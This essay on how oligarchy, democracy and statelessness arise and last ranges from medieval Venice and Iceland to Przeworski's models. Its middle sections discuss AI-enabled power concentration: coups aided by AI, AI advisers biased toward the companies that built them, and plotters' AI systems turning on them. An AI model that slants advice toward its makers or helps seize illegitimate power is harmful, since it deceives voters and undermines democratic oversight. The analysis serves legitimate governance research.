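Venice had a single head of state, the doge, but a hereditary nobility governed the city from the late thirteenth century. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, explain how trade first spread power more widely and then concentrated it. In 1032, merchants who had grown rich overseas stopped families from passing down the office of doge, and in 1172 they gained a parliament, the Great Council. Poorer people could join these merchants through a contract called the colleganza, in which an investor at home put up the money and a merchant with no capital made the voyage for a share of the profit.

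This brought newcomers into politics. Between the early 1260s and the mid-1290s, 47 of the 162 families on the Great Council lost all their seats, and 50 new families entered. In February 1297 the established families passed a law that made it easy for recent members to be re-elected and hard for anyone else to get in. By 1323 a man could sit on the council only if his father and grandfather had. Historians call this change the Serrata, or closure.

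The closure at first enlarged the council from about 415 members to about 950, because the nobles admitted 107 families that had held no seats just before 1297. Many of these families could have led opposition to the new system. Opponents still attempted armed revolts in 1300 and 1310. After the second, the nobles set up the Council of Ten, a secretive body that later had its own police. In 1355 Doge Marino Falier tried to overthrow the Great Council, and the Ten had him beheaded. The Ten were the kind of court that Myerson's model requires, because they could punish the leader immediately.

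The nobles also made it hard for any family to capture the doge's office. From 1268 to 1797, the Great Council chose the doge through a procedure that alternated between lots and votes (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007, *Electing the Doge of Venice*).

| Round | Who acts | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Great Council members aged 30 or over | Lot | 30 men |
| 2 | The 30 | Lot | 9 |
| 3 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals needed | 40 |
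| 4 | The 40 | Lot | 12 |
| 5 | The 12 | Vote, 9 approvals needed | 25 |
| 6 | The 25 | Lot | 9 |
| 7 | The 9 | Vote, 7 approvals needed | 45 |
| 8 | The 45 | Lot | 11 |
| 9 | The 11 | Vote, 9 approvals needed | 41 |
| 10 | The 41 | Vote, 25 approvals needed | The doge |

No family could have two members on the same committee, and a nominee's relatives could not vote. Molinari (2020) concludes that these rules were probably meant to stop any family from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control. Drawing lots made bribery difficult, because nobody knew in advance who would sit on the last committee. Popular candidates still usually won, because the committees also voted.

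The high approval thresholds also protected minorities. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated that if 480 electors were split between two candidates and the weaker side had at least 29 percent of them, the election would more likely than not reach a committee where neither side could proceed without the other's agreement. The later rounds changed the odds very little, and Mowbray and Gollmann suggest they were partly for show.

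Becoming doge brought limited rewards. A doge had to pay state expenses from his own pocket and could not profit from his position. In later centuries, officials examined a doge's conduct after he died and could fine his heirs.

These checks protected the nobles from one another but did nothing for other Venetians. Of the 75 doges elected under this procedure, 70 came from families that had a seat on the Great Council in 1297. In the decade after 1323, the nobles also closed the best trade routes to commoners. The state took over the galley convoys, which carried silk, spices and bullion, and let only nobles bid to operate them. A law of 1324 barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler found commoners in 51 percent of the colleganza contracts that survive from 1241 to 1261, in 27 percent of those from 1310 to 1323, and in only one of the 34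 from 1324 to 1342.

Wealth then became concentrated in fewer noble families. In the years after 1380, two-thirds of noble families took part in the galley trade. Between 1495 and 1529, 30 men from 17 families owned 38 percent of all galley shares. Some operators colluded to buy wool cheaply in Spain and sell it at a high price at home. Commoners could still trade in bulk goods on less profitable routes. No continuous record of Venetian wealth exists, so Puga and Trefler rely partly on about 7,000 noble marriages, which show that the families who had been most powerful before 1297 were still the best connected two centuries later.

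This regime fell to foreign conquest in May 1797, when the Great Council, threatened by Napoleon's army, voted to dissolve the republic. Polybius expected an oligarchy to fall once the founders' children turned greedy. The Venetian heirs did rig markets, but their regime lasted for centuries afterwards. Trade alone cannot explain this, because Genoa had similar wealth and its leading families repeatedly fought civil wars. Still, Venice is a single case, famous because it lasted, and its lagoon gave it protection that few other states have had.

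### Does every organisation end up under a few?

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that any large organisation produces oligarchy, even without a law like that of 1297. He studied European socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats, because a party committed to equality should be the least likely to have an elite. Thousands of members cannot settle daily business together, so they appoint full-time officials. The officials become experts, control the party's money and newspapers, and are soon hard to replace. Most members are busy or grateful and let the officials run the party. In time the officials care more about keeping the organisation and their own posts than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

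Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union, had two internal parties that regularly defeated each other in elections. Its local branches were independent, printers knew one another socially, and officials who lost an election could return to printing, which paid nearly as well. These conditions are unusual, so the case does not show that exceptions to the law are common.

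Another reply is that citizens may not need democracy inside each organisation if organisations compete. Voters can replace a party run by a few people, and customers can leave a company run by one person. Michels probably identified a strong tendency, but whether the few at the top of an organisation, including an AI company, can ignore everyone else depends on whether people have an alternative.

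### How AI companies could come to rule

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for an extreme case. AI must give one actor or a small group great power, they must use that power to disempower most people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company does not meet any of these conditions just by being very rich.

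Rose Hadshar, one of the three researchers behind the argument about AI-enabled coups, describes how this might happen in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from a nonprofit that gives career advice. She expects some combination of three routes:

- Power grabs. A small group uses AI to stage a coup or to seize another institution.
- Economic disempowerment. AI replaces most workers and the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Governments that get their revenue from AI companies have less reason to serve citizens, and one company or country might eventually outgrow the rest of the world combined.
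- Loss of understanding. Events move too fast for people to follow, companies keep their work secret, and the AI systems that people rely on for advice favour the companies that built them.

Each route makes the others easier. Wealth pays for lobbying, for instance, and a confused public is slower to notice a power grab. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said she gives more weight to wealth and understanding than Davidson does, while he focuses more on coups. She imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where a few people behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment. In her scenario, party officials use biased AI systems to pick candidates whom technology companies like, and the candidates compete over who will give voters the best benefits.

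The route through lost understanding is the least studied. Hadshar accepts that AI may not be much better than people at persuasion. She also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. AI research might not speed up much when AI does it, and voters, the media and existing elites would fight to keep their power. Would-be plotters might also fear that their own AI systems would turn on them.

### Would a few developers stay ahead?

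The argument is strongest if a handful of developers hold a large lead for years. Hadshar points out that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public. They can also choose their customers, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. She thinks very few people might have access to the best models if models become more dangerous or competition weakens.

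But keeping a model private does not stop a competitor from building a similar one. Hadshar thinks many more companies might be able to compete if progress came to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing power a model uses while it works. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she still forecast gaps large enough to give a fairly small group of developers and their customers far bigger AI workforces than everyone else.

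A short lead matters more when progress is faster. If the amount of useful work a developer's AI can do doubles every year, a three-month lead means it can do about 19 percent more than competitors' AI (2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19). If the amount doubles every month, the same lead means it can do eight times as much. Hadshar worries about this second case, in which AI that improves AI turns a short lead into a large one before competitors can start the same process.

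Outgrowing the world would take longer. A company with 1 percent of world output would have to double in size relative to everyone else about 13 times to reach 99 percent. If it did so once a year, it would need to stay ahead for about 13 years, which would be hard without stopping others from catching up.

Hardware might be a better means of controlling access to AI than software, because a person who downloads a model still needs AI chips to run thousands of copies. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures suggest that if a few companies did come to rule, some might be chip makers and data-centre owners, on whom most AI developers depend.

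### Companies and states

The nobles of Venice were the state, so they had courts, prisons and a navy, which AI companies lack. The companies' executives live in countries whose police can arrest them, and their data centres are large buildings that need permits and electricity. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted a share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group that would have been the world's largest, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. Ma then disappeared from public view for months.

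Companies have occasionally governed. The East India Company ruled much of India with its own army, but it still lost power to the British state, which had chartered it. Parliament transferred the company's powers to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion that began among its soldiers.

A state could lose this advantage if it came to depend on the companies for its defence. Hadshar points out that if one developer were far ahead, only its own systems might be good enough to check the AI it sold to the military, and those systems could be biased. A government is also more likely to want to control a powerful AI company than to shut it down. Officials and executives might then rule together, as in one of Hadshar's invented scenarios, where a secret council of both directs all American AI development.

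### One winner, a wider group or a cartel

If AI companies gained political power, one person might still end up with all of it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. The employees had this influence because the company could not work without them. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could make a company's leader less dependent on the board and senior staff, just as it could make a ruler less dependent on soldiers. Such a takeover could also be hard to see. The partners Svolik describes can at least notice when a minister disappears, but rival companies may not know how good a competitor's private model has become.

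The group could instead widen. Cheap models that anyone can download could help small businesses compete, as the colleganza helped poor merchants in Venice, and competition gives companies a reason to sell their best systems widely. Newcomers might then catch up with established developers, much as new families were entering the Great Council before 1297. This is more likely if the leading developers stay only a short time ahead, though the Venetian families closed the council because newcomers were doing so well.

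A lasting cartel of AI companies looks hardest to build. Venetian nobles shared one city, intermarried and had the Council of Ten to punish anyone who tried to take more power. The leading AI companies are rivals, some American and some Chinese, and no single institution can punish them all. Competition law in many countries forbids them to divide up a market. An agreement among them also could not stop an outsider from building a competing model.

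A government could protect AI companies from challengers by reserving advanced chips or the right to train large models for a few approved firms, as Venice reserved its galleys for nobles. It might have good reasons, such as keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading, and regulation need not shield companies from competition. But Myerson's model suggests that companies with less to fear from challengers would have little reason to let anyone else in.

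## What sustains rule by all, and would it survive if human labour lost its value?

In most rich countries almost every adult can now vote, even though oligarchs have little reason to share power when nobody threatens them. One explanation is that states came to need their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and had to offer them something in return. If that need is what sustains democracy, AI that can do the work and the fighting would remove its main support. Other explanations give more weight to national wealth, or to parties becoming used to taking turns in office.

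### Rule by lot and rule by election

In the fourth century BCE, any adult male citizen of Athens could attend the Assembly, which met about 40 times a year and voted on laws, treaties and war. A Council of 500 prepared its business. Each of the city's ten tribes supplied 50 councillors by lot, and nobody could serve more than twice. The Athenians also chose juries and most of their several hundred yearly officials by lot, but elected their generals. Aristotle regarded the lot as democratic and election as oligarchic, presumably because voters tend to pick men who are rich or well known.

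Athens had perhaps 30,000 adult male citizens. Over 30 years the Council alone had 15,000 places to fill, and no one could serve more than twice, so at least 7,500 different men must have sat on it. Citizens therefore literally ruled, by taking turns, though most inhabitants were not citizens.

In a modern democracy nearly all adults can vote, but a few hundred politicians govern. "All" rule only in the sense that they can choose and dismiss their rulers. An Athenian would probably have called this system an oligarchy. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defends this modest form of democracy in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*. He argues that people will always disagree about values and about who should get what, so a way of changing governments without bloodshed is worth having even if it brings neither equality nor justice.

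### Why losers give up power

An election transfers power only if the loser accepts the result. In April 2026 Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister for 16 years and had weakened the courts and the press. Many people had doubted that he would leave office, but Michigan Public's *Hungary's Viktor Orbán concedes defeat, ending 16 years in power* (2026) reports that he congratulated his opponent, Péter Magyar, early on election night.

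Przeworski explains such concessions with a thought experiment in which a coin toss decides who governs. Losers would gain in the short run by rebelling, but may do better by waiting for the next toss. Winners would gain by cancelling future tosses, but that could provoke a rebellion. If both sides expect to do better by obeying the result, the arrangement can last without outside enforcement.

He states the conditions in general terms, and some invented numbers show how they work. Suppose two parties share an income of 100 per term. The party in office takes 70, the other gets 30, and both value next term's income at 80 percent of this term's. Either party can fight instead of obeying the toss. A fight costs each side 50, and the victor keeps all the income for good, which is worth 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. If e is the incumbent's chance of winning the next toss, the gap D between the two parties'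 prospects under the rules is this term's 40 plus whatever part of the gap they expect to persist:

D = 40 + 0.8(2e − 1)D

Obeying is worth (500 − D)/2 to the loser and (500 + D)/2 to the winner.

| Who is deciding | Incumbent's chance at the next toss | Decider's chance of winning a fight | Value of obeying | Value of fighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loser | 50% | 50% | 230 | 200 |
| Loser | 90% | 50% | 194 | 200 |
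| Winner | 50% | 50% | 270 | 200 |
| Winner | 50% | 90% | 270 | 400 |

The loser of an election waits for the next one if it will be fair, and rebels if the incumbent has almost completely rigged it. The winner keeps holding elections only while the other side could mount a serious rebellion.

Przeworski argues that the two parties alternate in power, rather than agree on a permanent division of the income, because no agreement can cover every future event. Whoever decided the matters an agreement left open would use that power to weaken the other side.

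A coin toss could do that too, so it doesn't explain why people vote. Przeworski thinks a vote count shows each side roughly how many people would fight for the other. He adds that the count no longer indicates strength once war becomes professional and technical. He was not writing about AI, but an automated army would be the extreme case. A party with 30 percent of the vote and control of the drones would be in the position shown in the table's last row.

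Habit also seems to help sustain rule by all. LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) describes evidence that each change of government by election makes the next one more likely, and that constitutional breakdowns stop between the fifth and ninth such changes. Countries that manage so many changes may have been stable for other reasons, so habit probably explains only part of the pattern.

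Electoral and constitutional rules matter too. Przeworski reports an expected life of 72 years for parliamentary democracies and 21 for presidential ones, and finds that democracies fall more often when one party holds over two-thirds of the seats. Hungary's new government has such a majority, as its old one did. According to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a pamphlet from the campaign group D-Hub, Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats with 55 percent of the vote and began to reshape the courts and the media in its first hundred days. Orbán's party has reason to keep accepting defeat only if it expects a fair chance at the next election.

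### The income threshold

Election losers have accepted defeat most reliably in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that drew at least half their income from oil. Where income per person was under $1,000 a year (in 1985 prices, adjusted for purchasing power), a democracy had a 12.5 percent chance of falling each year and could expect to last eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, it could expect to last about 18 years. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, where income per person was $6,055 in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level and none fell, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones did.

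This held during recessions too. In countries under $2,000, incomes shrank in 107 of the years observed, and democracy fell the following year in 12 of those cases. Above the threshold, incomes shrank in 252 of the years observed, and democracy never fell.

Przeworski later wrote that democracies with incomes above $6,000 per person "last forever", but the data can't show that. If their true risk of collapse were 0.4 percent a year, half would fall within 173 years, yet there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collapse in 736 country-years.

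The study found that wealth protected existing democracies, however they had begun, but that dictatorships did not reliably become democratic as they grew richer. Singapore remained a dictatorship even when its income per person reached $11,698. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people who are already comfortable gain less from seizing everything by force, and that a rich country takes longer to recover from the damage done in the fight.

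Later evidence mostly supports them. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, used data from 1920 to 2019 and excluded wealth from oil and similar rents. They estimated that an average democracy of the early twenty-first century would have a slightly over one in three chance of surviving 20 years at an income of $1,000, rising to 60 percent at $5,000, 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000.

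Scholars dispute the few exceptions. Brownlee warned in Good Authority's *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (2016) that Turkey might break the rule, and he and Miao now count Turkey and the Maldives as exceptions. They place Thailand's 2014 coup just below the line. In Gultasli's 2026 interview, *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski says that Thailand is the only democracy to have fallen above it. Scholars disagree partly because a coup has a date, whereas there is no agreed point at which an elected president who takes over the courts and broadcasters one at a time has ended democracy.

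Wealth seems to be a weaker defence against that kind of erosion. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean, 2024) reports that Rachel Beatty Riedl and colleagues found declines in nearly 40 democracies since 1990, half of them above the threshold. Most did not become dictatorships. Brownlee and Miao count 22 countries that declined between 2000 and 2019 without breaking down, more than two-thirds of all that declined.

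### How far democracy has declined

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate political institutions in almost every country. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem's data to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005. Democracy was deteriorating in 44 countries and improving in 18.

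V-Dem's report no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, a status the country had held for over 50 years. V-Dem's measure of how far Congress constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, while its measures of American elections stayed stable.

The size of the democratic decline depends on whether countries are weighted by population. The world is back at its 1978 level of democracy if they are, but at its 1995 level, only 10 percent below the 2012 peak, if every country counts equally. India accounts for much of the difference, because it has more than a sixth of the world's people and V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy. Przeworski told Gultasli that he sees no worldwide crisis, though he thinks democracy is in real danger in the United States. He questions what it means to say that most people live under authoritarian governments, and he points out that voters in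 Poland and Hungary removed governments that had been undermining democracy.

The two positions are partly compatible. V-Dem measures the quality of courts, media and legislatures as well as elections, while Przeworski mainly asks whether a government can still lose an election. Hungary under Orbán scored badly on V-Dem's measures, but its government could still be voted out.

### Is democracy a fad?

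All these data come from a short stretch of history. In his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, notes that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last 200. Some small Greek states came close to real democracy but lost it after a couple of centuries. Garfinkel thinks we can infer little from a two-century trend alone, since many such trends have reversed. Witch-hunting in Europe, for example, took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

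He then asks what changed 200 years ago, and borrows an answer from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that industrialisation gave elites less to fear from voters. Before it, the rich owned land, which a popular government could easily divide among the poor. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Owners also gained from public schooling, because they needed educated workers.

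Industrialisation also made it riskier for rulers to refuse people the vote. Workers crowded into cities, where they could organise. Governments needed mass armies, and conscripts could refuse to serve. A strike or riot did more damage to an economy with long supply chains than to one based on farming.

Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo both changes. If machines did the work, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and if machines also policed the streets, protest would be much less effective. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because people living on welfare payments would have a strong reason to vote for higher ones. He compares the present to a valley between industrialisation and automation where democracy happens to grow well. He gave about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a much smaller share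 of people will live in democracies than today.

The argument from history is the weaker of the two. Garfinkel names some trends that reversed and others that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but nobody has counted how often each happens. Klimm's long-run projection cannot show whether rule by all will last either, because it assumes that the last two centuries are typical. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI changes the conditions that sustain rule by all.

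The economic half of the argument also has a gap. Ancient kings depended on peasants and soldiers too, yet for thousands of years their subjects got no vote. Not every extension of the vote followed a threat of revolt either. Swiss men, for example, gave women the national vote in a 1971 referendum without any such fear. Even if elites first conceded elections because they needed workers, elections would not necessarily end when that need did. Przeworski and Limongi found that the conditions under which democracies arise differ from those under which they survive.

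### Income from AI and income from oil

Some governments already rely largely on income that their people do not produce, such as oil revenue. Because it does not depend on taxing wages, a government that sells oil gains less from having citizens who are educated, healthy and free to start businesses. It needs only enough roads and workers to get the oil to port. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect income from AI to work the same way, with states taxing a few AI companies and losing the incentive to invest in anyone else. They think the effect would be stronger, because oil runs out and still needs people to extract it.

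They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which was 11.5 percent in the average rich country in 2022. A steep rise in that share, with income taxes falling, would mean that states were coming to depend on companies instead of workers.

Oil states vary too much for the comparison to give a single forecast. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which they say pushed Oman's ruler to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with AI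 surveillance and autonomous drones would not need to fear revolt.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It is among the three most democratic countries in V-Dem's ranking, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine attribute this combination to the honest bureaucracy and stable democracy that Norway had before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

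Botswana fits that account. It has held competitive elections since independence in 1966 and became rich in diamonds soon afterwards. In 2024 its ruling party lost power for the first time and left peacefully. Venezuela is an exception. When Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, the country had been an electoral democracy for four decades, with oil throughout, but it is now among V-Dem's lowest-ranked countries. Existing institutions seem to make democracy more likely to survive resource wealth, but they don't guarantee it.

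Norway is also a mild test, because its government still needs taxpayers. Drago and Laine list it among states that rely mostly on resources, but by their own figures oil supplies about 30 percent of its government revenue, against 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Kuwait is closer to the case they fear. Its government gets most of its money from oil, and its citizens elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir suspended that parliament for up to four years and met little resistance. Kuwait was never a full democracy, since the emir always chose the prime minister, but its voters had few ways to punish him for ignoring them.

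In all these countries, people still pump the oil, staff the ministries and carry the guns, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed no workers or soldiers.

### Voters whom nobody needs

Retired people are the closest test case in rich democracies, since most of them neither work nor fight. In July 2024 the British government took a winter heating payment away from all but the poorest pensioners. It quickly lost support, and in June 2025 it restored the payment to about nine million people. Pensioners could not threaten to strike, and votes alone changed the policy. This is evidence against the claim that people need economic leverage to be heard.

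But the pensioners' votes counted because judges, officials and police officers would have enforced an election result. Without that enforcement, people can lose the vote even if the economy depends on their labour. After the Civil War, the American South's cotton economy depended on Black labour, and the Constitution guaranteed Black men the vote from 1870. But once federal troops stopped protecting them in 1877, white southerners used violence, and later poll taxes and literacy tests, to keep most of them from voting until the 1960s.

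Both cases suggest that democracy depends on people's role in enforcement at least as much as on their economic value, so it matters which jobs are automated. A democracy might survive the automation of offices and factories if people still staffed its courts, police and army, but it could be in danger much earlier if those were automated first.

Mass unemployment could still weaken a democracy by increasing inequality. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes found in 2024 that unequal democracies were more likely to elect leaders who then undermined democracy. Hungary was an exception because it was more equal than 80 percent of democracies, according to a paper published by Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. If AI made a country rich on average while most of its people lost their incomes, that average might no longer protect its democracy, because Przeworski's explanation of the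 threshold depends on the people who might fight being comfortable themselves.

### One adviser for every voter

Voters also need to judge well enough to remove bad governments. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a crowd can be wiser than its members. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of n voters, an odd number, independently gets it right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is:

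P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is 55 percent, the majority is right about 57 percent of the time with three voters, about 84 percent with 101 and over 99 percent with 1,001. If p is below one half, the majority in a large crowd is almost always wrong.

The result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, depends on voters making their judgments independently. If all 101 voters follow one AI adviser that is right 55 percent of the time, the majority is also right 55 percent of the time, no better than a single voter. Most of the benefit of majority voting is lost even if only 21 of the 101 follow the adviser. If the other 80 think for themselves, the majority is right about 58 percent of the time, because the 21 always err together.

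A good adviser could still be worth following. One that was right 90 percent of the time would beat the 101 independent voters, though not the 1,001. Voters have also never been fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and listen to the same party leaders. The new risk is that a handful of companies could supply the advice for most of a country, so a fault or deliberate bias in one model would reach millions of voters at once.

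Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argues in a Nepali Times opinion piece that AI will increasingly shape what people believe and may make closed political systems more stable than open ones. Hungary's election is weak evidence against this. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* describes an AI propaganda campaign by Orbán's side that failed to persuade voters, and he lost by 19 points. D-Hub is partisan, though, and voters could recognise and mock the propaganda. A slight bias in an AI assistant they trusted would be harder to notice.

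Many political questions have no right answer because people want different things. Przeworski points out that Condorcet himself thought societies had adopted majority rule to keep the peace, by giving authority to those who already held the force.

### AI that helps people agree

AI might also help large groups reason together, which neither Athens nor modern parliaments managed for more than a few thousand people at a time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse want developers to build such tools early. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in a decade or less. At that pace, a government elected for four years would face about 40 years' worth of technological change before voters could replace it.

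The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who based legitimate government on free discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined those rankings, as in an election, to pick a winner. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine used their criticisms to write a new one.

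More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. Opinions did not converge in the same way when participants only read one another's views. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's position.

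The margin over human mediators was small, and those mediators were ordinary participants, so a trained professional might have done better. But the system used Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than today's. A larger concern is that the system searched for statements people would endorse without checking whether they were true.

Trials with real governments have since involved more people. In early 2025 officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of the city, submitted ideas and voted on one another's, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. Most of the ideas drew wide agreement across party lines. California began a similar programme the same year, asking survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires about the recovery. Participants in such trials choose to take part,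 so even a large group may not be representative of the population.

### A voice or power

Officials in Bowling Green did not have to act on the results. That separates these trials from Athens, where the Council prepared the agenda but the Assembly's vote was law. Citizens' assemblies held without AI show why this matters. In 2019 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He then rejected some, and his government weakened many others. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament put the question to a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed, which changed the constitution.

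Better deliberation could give citizens some power indirectly. In Przeworski's account, election winners and losers obey the rules because each side can see how many people would resist if it didn't. If a deliberation tool quickly showed that 80 percent of a country opposed a measure, those people could organise resistance more easily. But the government could also use the tool to decide whom to watch, and if it no longer needed people to enforce its decisions, knowing that 80 percent opposed the measure would not make it back down.

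Hungary may soon show how much say citizens get when they have real formal power. Magyar's party already has enough seats to change the constitution on its own, but *Breaking the Spell* reports that his government has promised to spend 12 to 18 months drafting a new one with direct public participation, and then to hold a referendum on it.

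## Can a society be ruled by no one?

A referendum or a citizens' assembly changes something only if a government carries out the result. That is impossible where there is no government, and unlikely where nobody in the government is responsible for what it does. Both situations count as rule by none. People lived without governments for most of human history, and some did so for centuries alongside states. Government without responsibility is a newer worry, and AI could make that lack of responsibility far more complete.

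### Why Hobbes and Nozick expected a state

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them are at war. He meant a lasting readiness to fight, even when nobody is fighting. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help, so nobody is safe. People fight to take what others have, to protect themselves by striking first, and to avenge insults. No one would farm or build if others might take the results, and life would be "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

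The fear of being attacked first matters most in this argument, because it affects even people who would prefer peace. Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two neighbours, striking first is worth 6, and suffering an attack is worth 0. If one neighbour thinks the other will attack with probability q, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) to him, so striking first is better once q passes 40 percent. The other neighbour can work this out too, which gives him more reason to strike. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish whoever attacks, and the same fear of war made him reject divided sovereignty.

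Hobbes admitted that kings were an exception. They have no ruler above them and keep their armies ready to fight one another, but he thought this caused less misery because it kept their subjects in work. So groups may be able to live without a common ruler more easily than individuals can.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick also predicted that a state would emerge, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he started with people who pay private agencies to protect their rights, rather than with a war of everyone against everyone. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the other's clients move to it. If each wins near its own base, each ends up with a territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree on a common court to avoid fighting. In every case, nearly everyone in an area comes under one system of protection. A second-best product can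 survive in most markets, but a second-best agency loses clients because it can do little to protect them against clients of the best one.

Some people in the area might still protect themselves. Nozick argued that the dominant agency has the right to stop them from punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable. It then owes them compensation for leaving them defenceless, and the cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too. The agency now has a near-monopoly of force and protects everybody, so it is a minimal state, although nobody set out to found one.

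The economist David Friedman, who thinks private firms could replace government entirely, replies that agencies could go on hiring arbitrators without ever merging. He concedes that this arrangement is safer with thousands of agencies than with two or three. The economist Randall Holcombe gave a darker version of Nozick's story in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2007 debate about anarchy. As a child he saw a boy offer to guard his father's car outside a baseball stadium for a dollar, and he suspects the boy would have damaged the car if they had refused. He expects protection firms to become mafias, fight over territory and end up as governments, perhaps worse than the ones people have now. Bruce Benson argued in the same debate that extortion pays best when victims cannot move their wealth, as when a farmer's wealth is in land, whereas a merchant can leave with his money.

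### Medieval Iceland

Iceland is the best-known historical test of these predictions. Norse settlers arrived from about 870, founded a national assembly around 930, and had no king until they accepted Norway's between 1262 and 1264. *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018) describes how they governed themselves. The only public official, the Lawspeaker, had no executive power. Chieftains voted on laws and appointed judges. A chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, give away or leave to an heir. Farmers chose which chieftain to follow and could publicly leave him for another, usually one in the same quarter of the country.

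The winner of a lawsuit had to enforce the verdict himself or find someone to do it. Killing was a civil offence, and the killer owed money to the victim's family. A family too weak to collect could transfer its claim to someone stronger. If the killer refused to pay, the court could outlaw him, and anyone could then kill him without penalty.

Gogłoza objects that modern anarchists describe only the top of this society. Although Iceland had no ruler, most Icelanders had a master. At the start of the twelfth century, about 4,560 people in a population of around 60,000, less than 8 percent, were farmers with full rights. Adults with no land of their own had to join a farmer's household, and could make or renew the agreement only during four days each spring. They counted as followers of whichever chieftain the farmer had chosen.

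Medieval Icelanders do not seem to have been poorer for lacking a state. In *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, Geloso and Leeson compared skeletons and found that Icelanders were probably taller than medieval English, Norwegian and Scottish people, though shorter than Swedes. An Icelandic man earned roughly 48 grams of silver a year, compared with 311 in England, but silver did not buy the same amount in both countries. After adjusting for this, they conclude that living standards under medieval states were apparently no higher than in Iceland. One of their Icelandic samples has only six skeletons, so the evidence can at most rule out a large difference.

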